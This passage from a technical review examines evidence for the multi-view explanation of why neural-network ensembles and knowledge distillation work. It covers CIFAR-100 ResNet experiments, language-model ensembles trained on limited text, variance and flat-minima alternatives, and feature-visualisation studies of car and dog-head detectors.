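| Averages of eight channels | 71.60% | 76.31% | 68.85% | 72.90% |

Allen-Zhu and Li emphasise that in version (a), splitting the channels lowers a single network's accuracy by more than five points but the ensemble's by less than two. They conclude that the layer contains several views and that the ensemble collects these views even when each member lacks most of them.

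However, the eight networks in the split ensemble together receive every channel, so the ensemble's small drop in accuracy is not surprising. Averaging is a harder test because it destroys information for all the members. It lowers the ensemble's accuracy by 4 points in version (a) and by almost 7 in version (b). For the narrower ResNet-28 in version (b), averaging only four channels at a time lowers the ensemble's accuracy from 74.47% to 68.03%. Only the widest networks lose little accuracy. ResNet-28-10 has 160 channels after the first block, and its ensemble drops from 84.05% to 83.69% when Allen-Zhu and Li average those channels in groups of eight.

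The table also helps to separate the effect of the seed from the effect of the input. With all channels, the ensemble gains about 4 points over a single network in both versions. With averaged channels it gains 4 to 5 points. With split channels it gains 8 to 9. According to the main text, the eight networks share one set of pretrained layers, so members of the averaged ensemble all receive the same input and differ only in how they learned from it. The additional gain in the split ensemble then comes from handing out different inputs, which ordinary training with different seeds does not do. (The appendix mentions eight seeds for the pretrained layers, in which case the inputs would differ in every row and the comparison would be less clean.)

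Redundant channels also don't have to correspond to parts of an object. After the first block, each channel is still a filtered copy of the whole photograph, so wheels, windows and headlights may all remain visible when seven eighths of the channels are removed. Removing channels is therefore more like printing the photograph in fewer colours than covering the wheels. The test is good evidence that the early layers describe the same image in many overlapping ways, but the data claim is more specific, since it requires different parts of the image to each identify the class.

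### Language models with a fixed amount of text

The most extensive recent evidence comes from language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how to train the best model when text is scarce but computation is not. They note that each year the amount of text on the web grows by about 3%, while the computation spent on training grows fourfold.

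They allowed themselves 200 million tokens of web text, which is very little for a language model, and reused it many times. With the usual settings, models that were too large or trained for too long began to overfit: they fitted the training text better and better but did worse on new text. The best loss on new text was about 3.75. Kim and colleagues then tuned the weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero during training and so discourages memorisation. For the largest models, the best value was more than 30 times the standard one. With this change, larger models were consistently better, and the losses of four models with between 150 million and 1.4 billion parameters followed the curve

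$$L(N) = \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. If the curve continues to hold, even an infinitely large model trained this way would have a loss of 3.43.

Kim and colleagues then trained several 300-million-parameter models that differed only in their seeds, and averaged their scores for each possible next token. The loss of this ensemble approached an estimated limit of 3.34 as the number of members grew, and three members were enough to get below 3.43. The best settings for a single model were not the best for the members of a large ensemble. Training each member for twice as many passes over the text, with half the weight decay, lowered the estimated limit to 3.27. If the size of each member also grows without limit, the estimate is 3.17. A loss of 3.43 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 31 for the correct next token, while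 3.34 corresponds to 1 in 28 and 3.27 to 1 in 26.

These limits are extrapolations from four model sizes and small ensembles. Repeating the fits with three seeds moved the single-model limits by at most 0.02, which is small compared with the 0.09 gap between 3.43 and 3.34. But the ensemble members must be large enough, because an ensemble of 150-million-parameter models approaches a limit worse than 3.43.

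Ensembling also improves question answering. On three sets of multiple-choice questions about science and everyday physics, one 300-million-parameter ensemble member answered 58.5% correctly on average, and five together answered 63.0%. A single model with 1.4 billion parameters, nearly as many as the five combined, scored 60.7%.

Two further results resemble those from CIFAR. First, in early experiments, training ten models jointly through their combined output improved the loss by only 0.02 over a single model's. Second, a single model could learn most of what an ensemble had learned. Kim and colleagues had eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained a student model of the same size on a mixture of this text and the original 200 million tokens. The ensemble's loss was 3.32, the student's was 3.36, and the best ordinary model of that size had 3.57. By their calculation,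 the student kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. Its loss was also lower than the estimated limit for single models of any size.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the multi-view hypothesis explains why ensembles beat larger models. They also suggest that additional passes over the text, which make each member overfit more, may help the members learn different views. In text, a model might be able to predict the next word either from a phrase several sentences earlier or from the grammar of the current sentence. The paper does not identify the views, and none of its experiments isolates cues like these to check which models use them.

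In Kim and colleagues' training runs, the seed affects only the starting weights and the order of the text. They built ensembles in which only one of the two varied. Varying either one was enough for most of the gain, and varying the order helped more than varying the starting weights. The gain from order alone does not follow from Allen-Zhu and Li's theory. Their proof uses the whole dataset at every training step, so networks with identical starting weights would remain identical and averaging them would achieve nothing.

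The theory could perhaps be extended to accommodate this. If the first few batches happened to contain many cars with clearly visible headlights, they might give headlights the early lead that otherwise comes from the starting weights. There would still be a race between views, but the early batches would decide it, which is a case the theorems do not cover.

### Variance as a rival explanation

The standard explanation of ensembles is that averaging cancels errors that differ from member to member. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, write this down for squared error. Let $C_{\text{self}}$ be the expected squared error of one member, and let $C_{\text{cross}}$ be the expected product of the errors that two different members make on the same input. An ensemble of $E$ members then has the expected loss

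$$L_E = C_{\text{cross}} + \frac{C_{\text{self}} - C_{\text{cross}}}{E}.$$

For example, if $C_{\text{self}}$ is 1 and $C_{\text{cross}}$ is 0.6, an ensemble of four members has a loss of 0.7, and adding more members cannot bring the loss below 0.6. The same $1/E$ pattern holds approximately for cross-entropy, and Kim and colleagues found it in their ensembles.

The pattern does not favour either explanation, because the formula holds for any group of members trained in the same way, whatever makes their errors differ. Averaging reduces variance whether one network fails on cars without visible wheels and another on cars without visible headlights, or each adds random errors to the same underlying solution. The multi-view hypothesis is more specific: members differ because each has learned something useful that others lack.

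Allen-Zhu and Li argue against variance as the cause partly because test accuracy hardly varies between seeds. But two networks can have the same accuracy and still disagree about many individual images, so similar accuracy is weak evidence about variance in the formula's sense.

They also note that averaging can reduce the loss without improving any decision. The average of many untrained networks has a lower loss than a typical member because it is less confident, but its predictions are still no better than chance. This argument is stronger, and it also applies to the language models, where most of the evidence is measurements of loss. The gains on multiple-choice questions are partial evidence against it.

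Yang and colleagues explain some of the benefits of ensembling language models without referring to views. They trained models repeatedly on fixed collections of 10 to 100 million tokens. The loss on new text was lowest after about 9 to 14 passes and then rose. Averaging several models reduced the rise and moved the best stopping point later. With the same training computation, four models together had a loss 0.16 lower than one model of twice the width.

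They explain the pattern with a mathematical model in which each member has its own fixed random features. In the case they analyse most closely, with as many features as training examples, $C_{\text{self}}$ keeps growing during training, while $C_{\text{cross}}$ stays bounded. Training should therefore stop early for a single model but can continue longer for a large ensemble, because averaging suppresses the part of the error that grows. Kim and colleagues similarly found that members of an ensemble should overfit more than a single model, but here the result doesn't require competition between views, since the features never change.

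But fixed features cannot explain everything Kim and colleagues observed. In their language models, joint training achieved little and distillation worked well, whereas in Allen-Zhu and Li's NTK experiments, joint training was better than averaging and distillation barely worked. A full explanation therefore has to include how networks learn their features, even if much of the ensemble's gain comes from removing noise.

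Two other common accounts of ensembles don't specify which features the member networks learn. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review of the field, summarises both. Fort and colleagues found that networks trained from different seeds settle in separate low-loss regions with high-loss barriers between them. Wilson and Izmailov view an ensemble as an approximation to Bayesian averaging, which takes a weighted average of the predictions of all plausible networks. Both accounts are compatible with the multi-view hypothesis. Networks that detect different parts of a car could well lie in separate regions, but so could networks that compute nearly the same thing with different weights.

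### Could a larger network do the same?

An ensemble also has more parameters than any of its members. In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) argue that a single larger model would give much of the same benefit. The models they study learn only the weights of fixed random features and have more features than training examples, so they can fit the training data exactly.

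They prove that the average of infinitely many such models makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. The argument for finite models is that a model with $D$ features gives the infinitely wide model's prediction on average, with a variance roughly proportional to $1/D$. Averaging $M$ independent models divides the variance by $M$, making it roughly proportional to $1/(MD)$. A single model with $MD$ features has the same average prediction and about the same variance, so splitting a fixed total number of features among several models should make little difference.

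Dern and colleagues found the same with small neural networks that predict California house prices, where ensembles and larger single networks with the same number of parameters had similar errors. They also cite Abe and colleagues' study of image classifiers, in which the predictions of an ensemble, such as four ResNet-18s, correlated strongly with those of a single wider network.

Allen-Zhu and Li's own table offers some support. A single ResNet-34-2, which is twice as wide as an ordinary ResNet-34, scored 77.01%, slightly more than the 76.85% scored by an ensemble of ten ordinary ResNet-34s. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of parameters, so the wider network matched the ensemble with less than half as many. The wider network is a better comparison than the combined network of ten parts, which was a poor classifier for its size.

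Ensembles still help wide networks. ResNet-28-10 has about 25 times as many parameters as ResNet-28-2, yet an ensemble of ten still removes 17% of its errors, compared with 20% for the narrower network. The language model results are even harder to explain by capacity alone. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models beat the estimated limit for infinitely large single models, which it could not have done if it were only a substitute for a larger model. That estimate assumes one way of training, and a better method for large models might lower the limit.

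These results do not contradict Dern and colleagues' theorems, because the theorems concern fixed features and little or no regularisation, whereas Kim and colleagues' models learn their features and need strong weight decay. The house-price data also consist of only a few numbers per district, which limits how many redundant views they can contain, so under the multi-view hypothesis an ensemble should not help much there.

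### Do different seeds learn different features?

In *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, Zhang and Bottou (2022) examined the features that ensemble members learn, which higher accuracy or lower loss cannot establish. They trained several networks with the same data and settings but different seeds, and joined their internal representations into one list of features. The joined list added little information for the original task and kind of data, but when either changed, it was substantially better than the features of a single network of the same total size. Yunis's later experiments with pooled features reproduced this advantage.

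This comparison is the best evidence in the ensemble literature for the seed claim, because it shows that the networks learned different features and that the differences are useful. It also fits the theory's account of when the differences are useful. If most training images show both wheels and headlights, knowing both adds little until the images change. But the comparison does not show whether any of the additional features would have been enough to identify a class on its own.

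In some settings, changing the seed has little effect on a network's predictions. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examined networks that classify the nodes of a graph or predict properties of molecules. On the classification datasets, the ensemble's predictions were almost indistinguishable from its members', and the best single network sometimes did nearly as well as the ensemble, or better. The modest gains came almost entirely from reduced variance and better accuracy, not from better estimates of uncertainty. Like the Gaussian control, this suggests that the variation in predictions between seeds depends on the data and the architecture.

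Researchers who compare features across seeds also need a stable way to measure them. A popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks the internal activity of a larger one into features that people can interpret. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained many sparse autoencoders with different seeds and found that some features did not reappear from one run to the next. These unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare superficial patterns. Because the autoencoders vary, a difference between two lists of features does not prove that the networks they describe differ.

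In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) measured how disagreement between language models changes with size. They compared models in several families, some of which differed only in their seeds. Their measure of disagreement, the spread, is the average loss of the members minus the loss of their ensemble. It shrank slowly with the number of parameters $N$, in proportion to $N^{-\gamma}$ with $\gamma$ between about 0.08 and 0.20, so a tenfold increase in size reduces the spread by 17% to 37%. The avoidable loss that the ensemble does not remove fell faster, by roughly 32% to 53% for the same increase. Ensembles therefore recover a growing share of the avoidable loss as models get larger. This share would be expected to shrink if larger models learned everything that smaller models divide among themselves.

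Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also let models share the first part of their training and then continue separately with the data in different orders. The longer the shared part, the smaller the spread in the models' predictions. This fits a theory in which an early lead decides which features a network learns, since models that separate after their features are settled should have the same ones. But the spread shrank gradually, so if early leads are the cause, different features must be settled at different times. The spread could also shrink for other reasons, since it measures only predictions and not the features behind them.

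Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network can end up very similar. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) used adapters, small sets of additional weights that adjust a pretrained network to a new task, in this case predicting brain activity. Adapters from 15 different seeds changed the network's weights in almost unrelated directions, but their predictions had a correlation of 0.93. Each adapter also worked almost as well with another seed's final prediction layer as with its own, so the different weights were evidently computing nearly the same features.

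An ensemble can still help when its members share a starting point. Kim and colleagues continued training a pretrained model with three billion parameters on four billion tokens of mathematical text. One such model answered 35.8% of the questions on three mathematics tests correctly, and an ensemble of eight answered 40.6%. Averaging the models' weights worked slightly better than averaging their outputs, although averaging weights had produced almost random answers for models trained separately from the beginning. Models whose weights can be averaged have probably stayed close to one common solution, so the ensemble's gain may come more from removing noise than from combining different learned views.

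## Distillation: teaching one network the views it missed

Under the multi-view hypothesis, a network learns little more from car photographs once it can recognise them by their wheels. Distillation trains a network on the same photographs but uses an ensemble's predicted probabilities as labels. This recovers much of the ensemble's advantage, in language models as well as image classifiers. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the improvement to the small probabilities that the ensemble gives to the wrong classes.

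### How a soft label reveals a missed view

In the two-class example of cars and cats, a photograph of a car might include a headlight that slightly resembles a cat's eye. The photograph then contains wheels and headlights at weight 1 and a cat's eyes at weight 0.1. A network that has learned wheels and ears gives it a score of 1 for "car" and 0 for "cat". In a large ensemble, every member has learned either wheels or headlights, and about half have learned eyes, so the average scores are 1 and 0.05. Only the ratio matters here, and Allen-Zhu and Li write the single network's output as proportional to (2, 0) and the ensemble's as proportional to (2, 0.1).

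For a photograph of a car whose headlights look like eyes, an ordinary label sets the target for "cat" to 0, which doesn't train the network to detect eyes. The ensemble's soft label sets that target slightly higher. To match it across many such photographs, the student has to respond to the eye-like headlights, so it must learn to detect eyes. It therefore learns this view of cats from photographs of cars that it already classifies correctly.

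Trained networks are usually so confident that this signal would be tiny. If the student's scores are 10 and 0 and the ensemble's are 10 and 0.5, their probabilities for "cat" are 0.005% and 0.007%. Hinton and colleagues' method therefore divides the scores by a number $T$, called the temperature, before applying the softmax:

$$\hat{y}_j = \frac{\exp(o_j/T)}{\sum_{k} \exp(o_k/T)}.$$

With $T = 5$, the probabilities become 11.9% and 13.0%, a difference large enough to train on.

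The student could also memorise each soft label using the noise in the image, as a single network memorises the cars without wheels. But traces of a view are much more common than images in which it is the only view of its class. In the formal model, each view appears in a share $s/k$ of the images of other classes. With 100 classes and the largest allowed $s$, this is 2.5%, or about 1,200 images in a training set the size of CIFAR-100. In the earlier CIFAR-100 example, a network would have only 50 images from which to learn its missing view directly.

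### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 3 concerns a student that starts from new random weights and trains on the true labels and the ensemble's soft labels together, taking larger steps for the soft labels. The soft labels serve only to raise the student's probabilities where they are below the teacher's. With high probability, for at least 90% of the training steps, the student classifies every training example correctly and has an error rate of at most $0.001\mu$ on new examples. The ensemble has the same bound, whereas a network trained on the true labels alone has an error rate of about $0.5\mu$. The student must therefore have learned essentially all the views.

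Self-distillation is harder to explain because the teacher is a single network that has missed as many views as the student would. In Theorem 4, two networks with different seeds train separately on the ordinary labels. One of them then continues training to match the other's soft labels, and its error rate falls to at most $0.26\mu$.

This theorem also assumes that the two views of a class are almost equally strong in multi-view examples. Formally, $\sum_p z_p^q$ must lie between 1 and $1 + o(1)$ for both views, where $o(1)$ shrinks to zero as $k$ grows. A network is then about equally likely to learn either view. Two networks learn different views in about half of the classes, so together they learn about $1.5k$ of the $2k$ views. The student keeps its own views and adds its teacher's, which halves the number it is missing and lowers its error rate from $\mu/2$ to about $\mu/4$. Allen-Zhu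 and Li describe self-distillation as an implicit ensemble of two networks, distilled into one of them.

The student gains less when one view is stronger. If networks learn the stronger view 94% of the time, two networks learn different views for only $2 \times 0.94 \times 0.06$, or 11%, of the classes, and self-distillation lowers the error rate only from $0.50\mu$ to about $0.44\mu$.

### Distilled ResNets on CIFAR-100

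Allen-Zhu and Li distilled each of their ten-network ensembles into a single ResNet of the same architecture. For self-distillation, they used the best version of one network saved during training to teach another that started from new random weights. The procedure in Theorem 4 gave almost the same accuracy. The percentages in brackets show how much of the ensemble's gain over a single network each student recovered.

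| Architecture | Single network | Self-distilled | Distilled from ensemble | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 71.66% | 73.14% (29%) | 73.74% (40%) | 76.85% |
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.38% | 78.12% (37%) | 79.03% (56%) | 81.13% |
| ResNet-34-2 | 77.01% | 79.07% (46%) | 79.23% (50%) | 81.48% |
| ResNet-16-10 | 80.03% | 82.25% (70%) | 82.67% (84%) | 83.18% |
| ResNet-22-10 | 81.17% | 83.26% (66%) | 83.71% (80%) | 84.33% |
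| ResNet-28-10 | 81.51% | 83.56% (64%) | 83.81% (72%) | 84.69% |

Distillation helps every architecture, but only the widest networks come close to the theorem's prediction that the student recovers nearly all of the ensemble's gain. A narrow network may be too small to hold everything the ensemble has learned. If so, its size could also partly explain why it fails to learn some views from ordinary labels.

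The two-view model predicts that a single teacher should provide half as much improvement as an ensemble, but here it provided between 66% and 93% as much. Some of the benefit may therefore come from training on soft labels, regardless of which views the teacher learned. Having more than two views per class could also explain the wide networks' results. If each network learned a random 70% of the views, a single network would miss 30%, a self-distilled student 9%, and an ensemble almost none. The student would then get 70% of the ensemble's gain.

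Allen-Zhu and Li also distilled each ensemble into ten students with different seeds and averaged the students. If all ten had learned every view, averaging them should improve accuracy little. For ResNet-34, the students scored 73.57% on average and their ensemble scored 75.60%, a gain of 2.0 points compared with 5.2 for the original networks. Across the six architectures, the gain from averaging was between 23% and 48% of the gain before distillation. The students' ensemble did worse than the original ensemble in three cases and beat it by at most 0.2 points in the others.

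The students evidently differ less from one another than networks trained on ordinary labels do, as the theory implies. But ten networks that learn to reproduce the same outputs would become more alike whatever those outputs contained, so the result doesn't show that the students are more alike because they learned the same views.

### Repeating self-distillation

In *Revisiting Self-Distillation*, Pham, Cho, Joshi and Hegde tested the theory by making each student the teacher of the next. If every new network learns its teacher's views as well as some of its own, accuracy should keep rising.

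The balance assumption makes it possible to calculate by how much. Let $u_n$ be the share of classes in which the network lacks a view after $n$ rounds. At the start, $u_0 = 1$, because every class has one missing view. A new student lacks a view only if its teacher lacked it and the student's own seed also failed to select it, which happens half of the time. Therefore

$$u_n = \frac{u_{n-1}}{2}, \qquad \text{error from missing views} = \frac{\mu}{2}\,u_n = \frac{\mu}{2^{\,n+1}}.$$

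The error rate from missing views should halve with each round, from $\mu/2$ to $\mu/4$, $\mu/8$ and $\mu/16$. Theorem 4 proves only the first halving, and the later ones depend on the assumption that later rounds work the same way.

Pham and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for three rounds, giving equal weight to the true labels and the teacher's soft labels. These are the averages of three runs without strong data augmentation, next to a calculation in which the first-round gain comes entirely from missing views:

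| | Teacher | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy | 95.57% | 95.84% | 95.60% | 95.59% |
| Accuracy if missing-view errors halve | 95.57% | 95.84% | 95.98% | 96.04% |

One possible reply is that missing views cause only a few of the errors. Allen-Zhu and Li also repeated self-distillation and found the later gains "very incremental". In the calculation above, missing views account for 0.54 of the teacher's 4.43 percentage points of error, so the second and third rounds should add only about 0.14 and 0.07 points. The standard deviation between runs was as high as 0.17, so three runs could easily be too few to detect such gains.

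This reply explains why accuracy might level off, but not why it fell almost to where it started. If students inherit their teachers' views, the first-round gain should persist. The decline is small, but larger than expected from the variation between runs.

Other settings in the same table fit the theory better. With strong augmentation and a weight of 0.2 on the true labels, the ResNet improved in every round, from 97.15% to 97.24%, 97.39% and 97.44%. It also improved in every round with a weight of 0.8, but not with a weight of 0.5. No setting improved a second architecture, VGG16, in all three rounds.

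Pham and colleagues kept the weight on the true labels fixed from round to round, so they may have missed gains from tuning it. In linear regression, *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation* (2024) proves that several rounds can achieve a much lower error than one, provided that each round has its own optimal weight. *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (2026) proves that optimally tuned rounds never increase the error of a regularised linear model. These results show that a fixed weight can hide gains from further rounds, although linear models do not have competing views. In pretrained transformers, *Self-Distillation for Further Pre-training of Transformers* (2022) found that the first round provided most of the improvement on a flower-recognition task and later rounds added very little.

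Later students may also stop finding views of their own. Pham and colleagues found that the gap between the student's scores and its teacher's shrank with each round. *Knowledge Consistency between Neural Networks and Beyond* (2019) compared a final student's features with those of each earlier generation and found less inconsistency with the later generations. The paper interprets this as the features gradually becoming richer, but the same pattern would appear if each student mostly copied its teacher.

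A comparison by Pham and colleagues supports the idea of copying. They averaged the networks from successive rounds and compared this ensemble with one made of the same number of separately trained networks. In the idealised theory, a teacher and two generations of students together learn as many views as three separate networks. In the experiment, the ensemble of separate networks was more accurate at every stage.

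This may be because the students see the soft labels from the beginning. In Theorem 4, the student first learns its own views from ordinary labels, then trains on its teacher's soft labels. A student that trains on both together might learn the teacher's views first, classify the images correctly and never learn any others. If so, the first-round gain would also need a different explanation.

### Flat minima as a rival account

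Pham and colleagues propose that self-distillation works by leading the student to a flatter minimum of the loss. At a minimum, the loss cannot be reduced by any small change in the weights $w$. How quickly it rises around that point depends on the Hessian $H$, the matrix of its second derivatives:

$$L(w + \delta) \approx L(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta.$$

The largest eigenvalue of $H$ measures the curvature in the steepest direction. The trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues, is proportional to the average rise in the loss when all the weights change by a small random amount. A minimum is flat if both are small. The loss on new images differs from the loss on the training images, so its minimum lies in a slightly different place. If the minimum is flat, this difference should raise the network's loss on new images only a little.

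On CIFAR-10, the first student had a smaller trace and a smaller largest eigenvalue than its teacher. In later rounds both measures fluctuated around the first student's values, which fits the fact that accuracy mostly stopped improving. But on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the measurements don't fit so well:

| | Accuracy | Trace | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 95.23% | 197.53 | 9.24 |
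| Round 1 | 95.94% | 205.79 | 11.20 |
| Round 2 | 95.67% | 98.62 | 8.30 |
| Round 3 | 95.17% | 271.71 | 12.87 |

Only the third round, which produced the sharpest and least accurate network, fits the idea that flatter networks are more accurate. The most accurate student is sharper than its teacher by both measures, and the flattest student is less accurate than the student before it.

Networks at flatter minima were not always more accurate on CIFAR-10 either. Pham and colleagues also trained networks with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method designed to find flat minima. The self-distilled students were flatter than the SAM networks, but without strong augmentation they were less accurate. With the ResNet, SAM reached 96.25% and the best student reached 95.84%. Strong augmentation raised the teacher's accuracy from 95.57% to 97.15% but made its minimum sharper.

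Measuring flatness by the Hessian is also a problem because, in a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten changes the curvature but leaves every output the same. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, therefore included measures that such rescaling does not affect. They found that augmentation, weight decay and SAM often led image classifiers to sharper minima and made them more accurate on new images. These results weaken the assumption that a flatter student should be better, although the experiments did not involve self-distillation.

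Distillation doesn't always produce a flatter network. In *SPRKD* (2026), a student that copied a weak teacher almost perfectly ended with a Hessian trace of 408, compared with 71 for a control student. The poor teacher may have led the student to a poor solution, so this is not a direct test of ordinary self-distillation.

Other work gives flatness a larger role. In *Right Time to Learn*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) let the teacher train a few steps ahead of the student instead of in parallel. This raised accuracy by up to 2.31 percentage points on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, and they attribute the gain to flatter minima. Their teacher and student start from the same seed, so when the two also share an architecture, the multi-view theory suggests they would tend to learn the same views, leaving little for the teacher to pass on. *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation*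 (2026) derives a limit on a student's generalisation error that depends partly on the flatness of its teacher's minimum.

Both accounts could be true, because flatness describes how the loss responds to changes in the weights, while views concern what the network detects. A network that recognises cars by both wheels and headlights might have a flatter loss, since damage to one detector would leave the other working. Testing this would require measuring both the views the students have learned and the curvature of their loss.

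### Noise, speed and memorised labels

Soft labels can also help when the data doesn't have multiple views. Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025), in *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*, studied a linear classifier on two overlapping clouds of random points, some with wrong labels. Most of the benefit came from the teacher's predictions correcting those labels, and training on its predicted classes worked about as well as training on its full probabilities. Without wrong labels, a round of self-distillation lowered the error rate by less than 0.4 percentage points.

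This can hardly explain the results on CIFAR-100, where the teachers' predictions on the training images almost always matched the original labels. Self-distillation also lowered the accuracy of an NTK model, whose features stay fixed, from 31.90% to 27.64% on CIFAR-100, while it helped every ResNet. The benefit seems to depend on the ResNets' ability to learn new features.

Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, argue that distillation speeds up training but does not lead to a better final solution. In one of their models, the student is a generalised linear model, such as logistic regression, that sees only some of the teacher's inputs. They prove that it converges to the same solution with soft labels as with true labels, but with less random variation along the way, because the teacher's average prediction replaces noisy individual labels.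 Such a model has a single best solution, so learning one view cannot stop it from learning another. The ResNets had already reached about 100% training accuracy without distillation, so faster training alone would not explain why the students did better on new images.

In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) found that distillation helps more when data are scarce. Xie and colleagues cite a finding by Busbridge and colleagues that, given enough data, a distilled student is no better than the same model trained on true labels. Both results fit the multi-view theory, in which a network could learn a missed view from ordinary labels if it had enough examples that show only that view.

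Lanzillotta and colleagues also conclude that the teacher's particular probabilities matter, so distillation is more than label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the correct class to all the others equally. This would be expected if the probabilities reveal resemblances such as the one between a headlight and an eye. *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing* (2020) instead attributes the gains from repeated self-distillation to teachers becoming less certain and varying more in confidence between images.

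But soft labels can also carry useful information that is unrelated to views. In *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025), teachers memorised randomly assigned labels, so no feature of an input could reveal its class. Students then trained on the teachers' soft labels for only some of the inputs, yet could predict some of the memorised labels for the rest. A student can evidently learn part of its teacher's particular solution even when the data contain no views.

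The closest test of what students learn is *What Do Students Learn?* (Kang and Kim, 2026), which compared 18-layer ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 with and without a 152-layer teacher. It used a method from *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (Jiang, Baek and Kolter, 2023). The method takes the 50 main directions of variation in each network's last hidden layer, groups those that correspond across networks into features, and records which features are active for each image. The students shared 170 features with the teachers, while networks trained without a teacher shared 96. But the students used fewer features per image, about 60 instead of 71.

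Kang and Kim found that the students mainly lacked features that occur in few images, although one might expect students that had learned additional views to have more features. Some of the missing features could be accidental details that an ordinary network uses to memorise its leftover examples. A student that had learned the missing views would no longer need them. We can't tell from the number of features whether the students learned more views, because one direction of variation may combine wheels with windows, and a single view may be spread over several directions.

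## Feature visualisation: car detectors and units with several triggers

Feature visualisation is a way to find out what a unit responds to, which a count of features doesn't show. It either generates an image that strongly activates the unit or selects such images from a dataset. If a network has separate detectors for wheels and windows, these images can reveal them. It is harder to tell from the images whether the network could recognise a car by its wheels or windows alone.

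### How to make a picture of a unit

Training adjusts a network's weights while the images stay fixed. Feature visualisation keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. It starts from random noise, calculates how each pixel's colour affects the unit's activation, changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats these steps many times. The aim is to find the image

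$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left(a(x) - R(x)\right),$$

where $a(x)$ is the unit's activation for image $x$ and $R(x)$ is a penalty for looking unnatural.

*Feature Visualization* (2017), an illustrated guide to the method, shows that without such a constraint, the procedure produces noise and fine repeating patterns that excite the unit but don't occur in photographs. One remedy is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. Another is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. Researchers can also search only among images that a separate model of natural photographs can produce. These images look very realistic, but it is unclear which details come from the unit and which from the model.

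Selecting real photographs avoids these problems but can leave it unclear what a unit is responding to. Cars usually stand on roads, so a unit that responds to photographs of cars may be responding to the road. An optimised image helps to separate the two, because optimisation adds mainly what raises the unit's activation.

However, a single optimised image can hide a unit's other triggers. Suppose a unit's activation can reach 10 for wheels and 9 for headlights. The optimised image may then show only wheels. In one example from *Feature Visualization*, a unit's image resembled the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. Generating several images at once, with a penalty for similarity, produced some without eyes. The unit responded mostly to fur texture, and the photographs that activated it included one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

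### Windows above, wheels below

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined InceptionV1, a classifier trained on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They combined pictures of its units with a study of the weights between them. An earlier unit excites a later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. In one of the later layers they found a car detector, which combines windows at the top of its part of the image with wheels at the bottom.

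This is almost exactly the example that Allen-Zhu and Li chose, and it shows that one network can detect two parts of a car. It doesn't show that either part would be enough. Let $u$ and $w$ be the strengths of windows and wheels in an image, each between 0 and 1, and consider two hypothetical car detectors:

| Image shows | Unit A: $\max(0,\, u + w - 1)$ | Unit B: $(u + w)/2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Windows and wheels | 1 | 1 |
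| Windows only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wheels only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Unit A needs both parts, while unit B still responds at half strength when one is missing, which may be enough for the later layers to classify the image as a car. Only unit B would be an example of redundancy in the sense of the hypothesis. Yet both units respond most strongly to windows and wheels together, so optimisation would produce the same picture for each. Both also have positive weights from the same detectors, so a diagram of excitation and inhibition would look the same. They differ in how strong the weights are compared with the constant that unit A subtracts. Olah and colleagues describe where windows and wheels excite their car detector, but they do not report its response to one without the other.

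*An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) presented one unit as a dog-head detector, but the same ambiguity affects it. It might have been only a snout detector, since nearly every photograph of a dog's head includes a snout. The picture optimised to activate the unit contained a snout, eyes and fur in roughly the right arrangement. This is good evidence that the eyes and fur contribute, but the unit might still respond well to a snout alone.

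The car detector also shows why pictures of units can be hard to interpret. In the next layer, the network spreads the information about cars over several units that mainly detect dogs, rather than keeping an equally pure car detector. This arrangement is called superposition. Olah and colleagues suggest that it saves units, and that a later layer can still distinguish cars from dogs because the two seldom appear together.

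Some units therefore have unrelated triggers. One InceptionV1 unit responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. According to Olah and colleagues, its feature visualisations show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately, with no feature common to them all. The unit therefore doesn't seem to be an instance of the resemblance between headlights and cats' eyes that Allen-Zhu and Li use to explain distillation. Its triggers aren't redundant either, because a cat's face and the front of a car are cues for different classes.

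### Dog heads facing left or right

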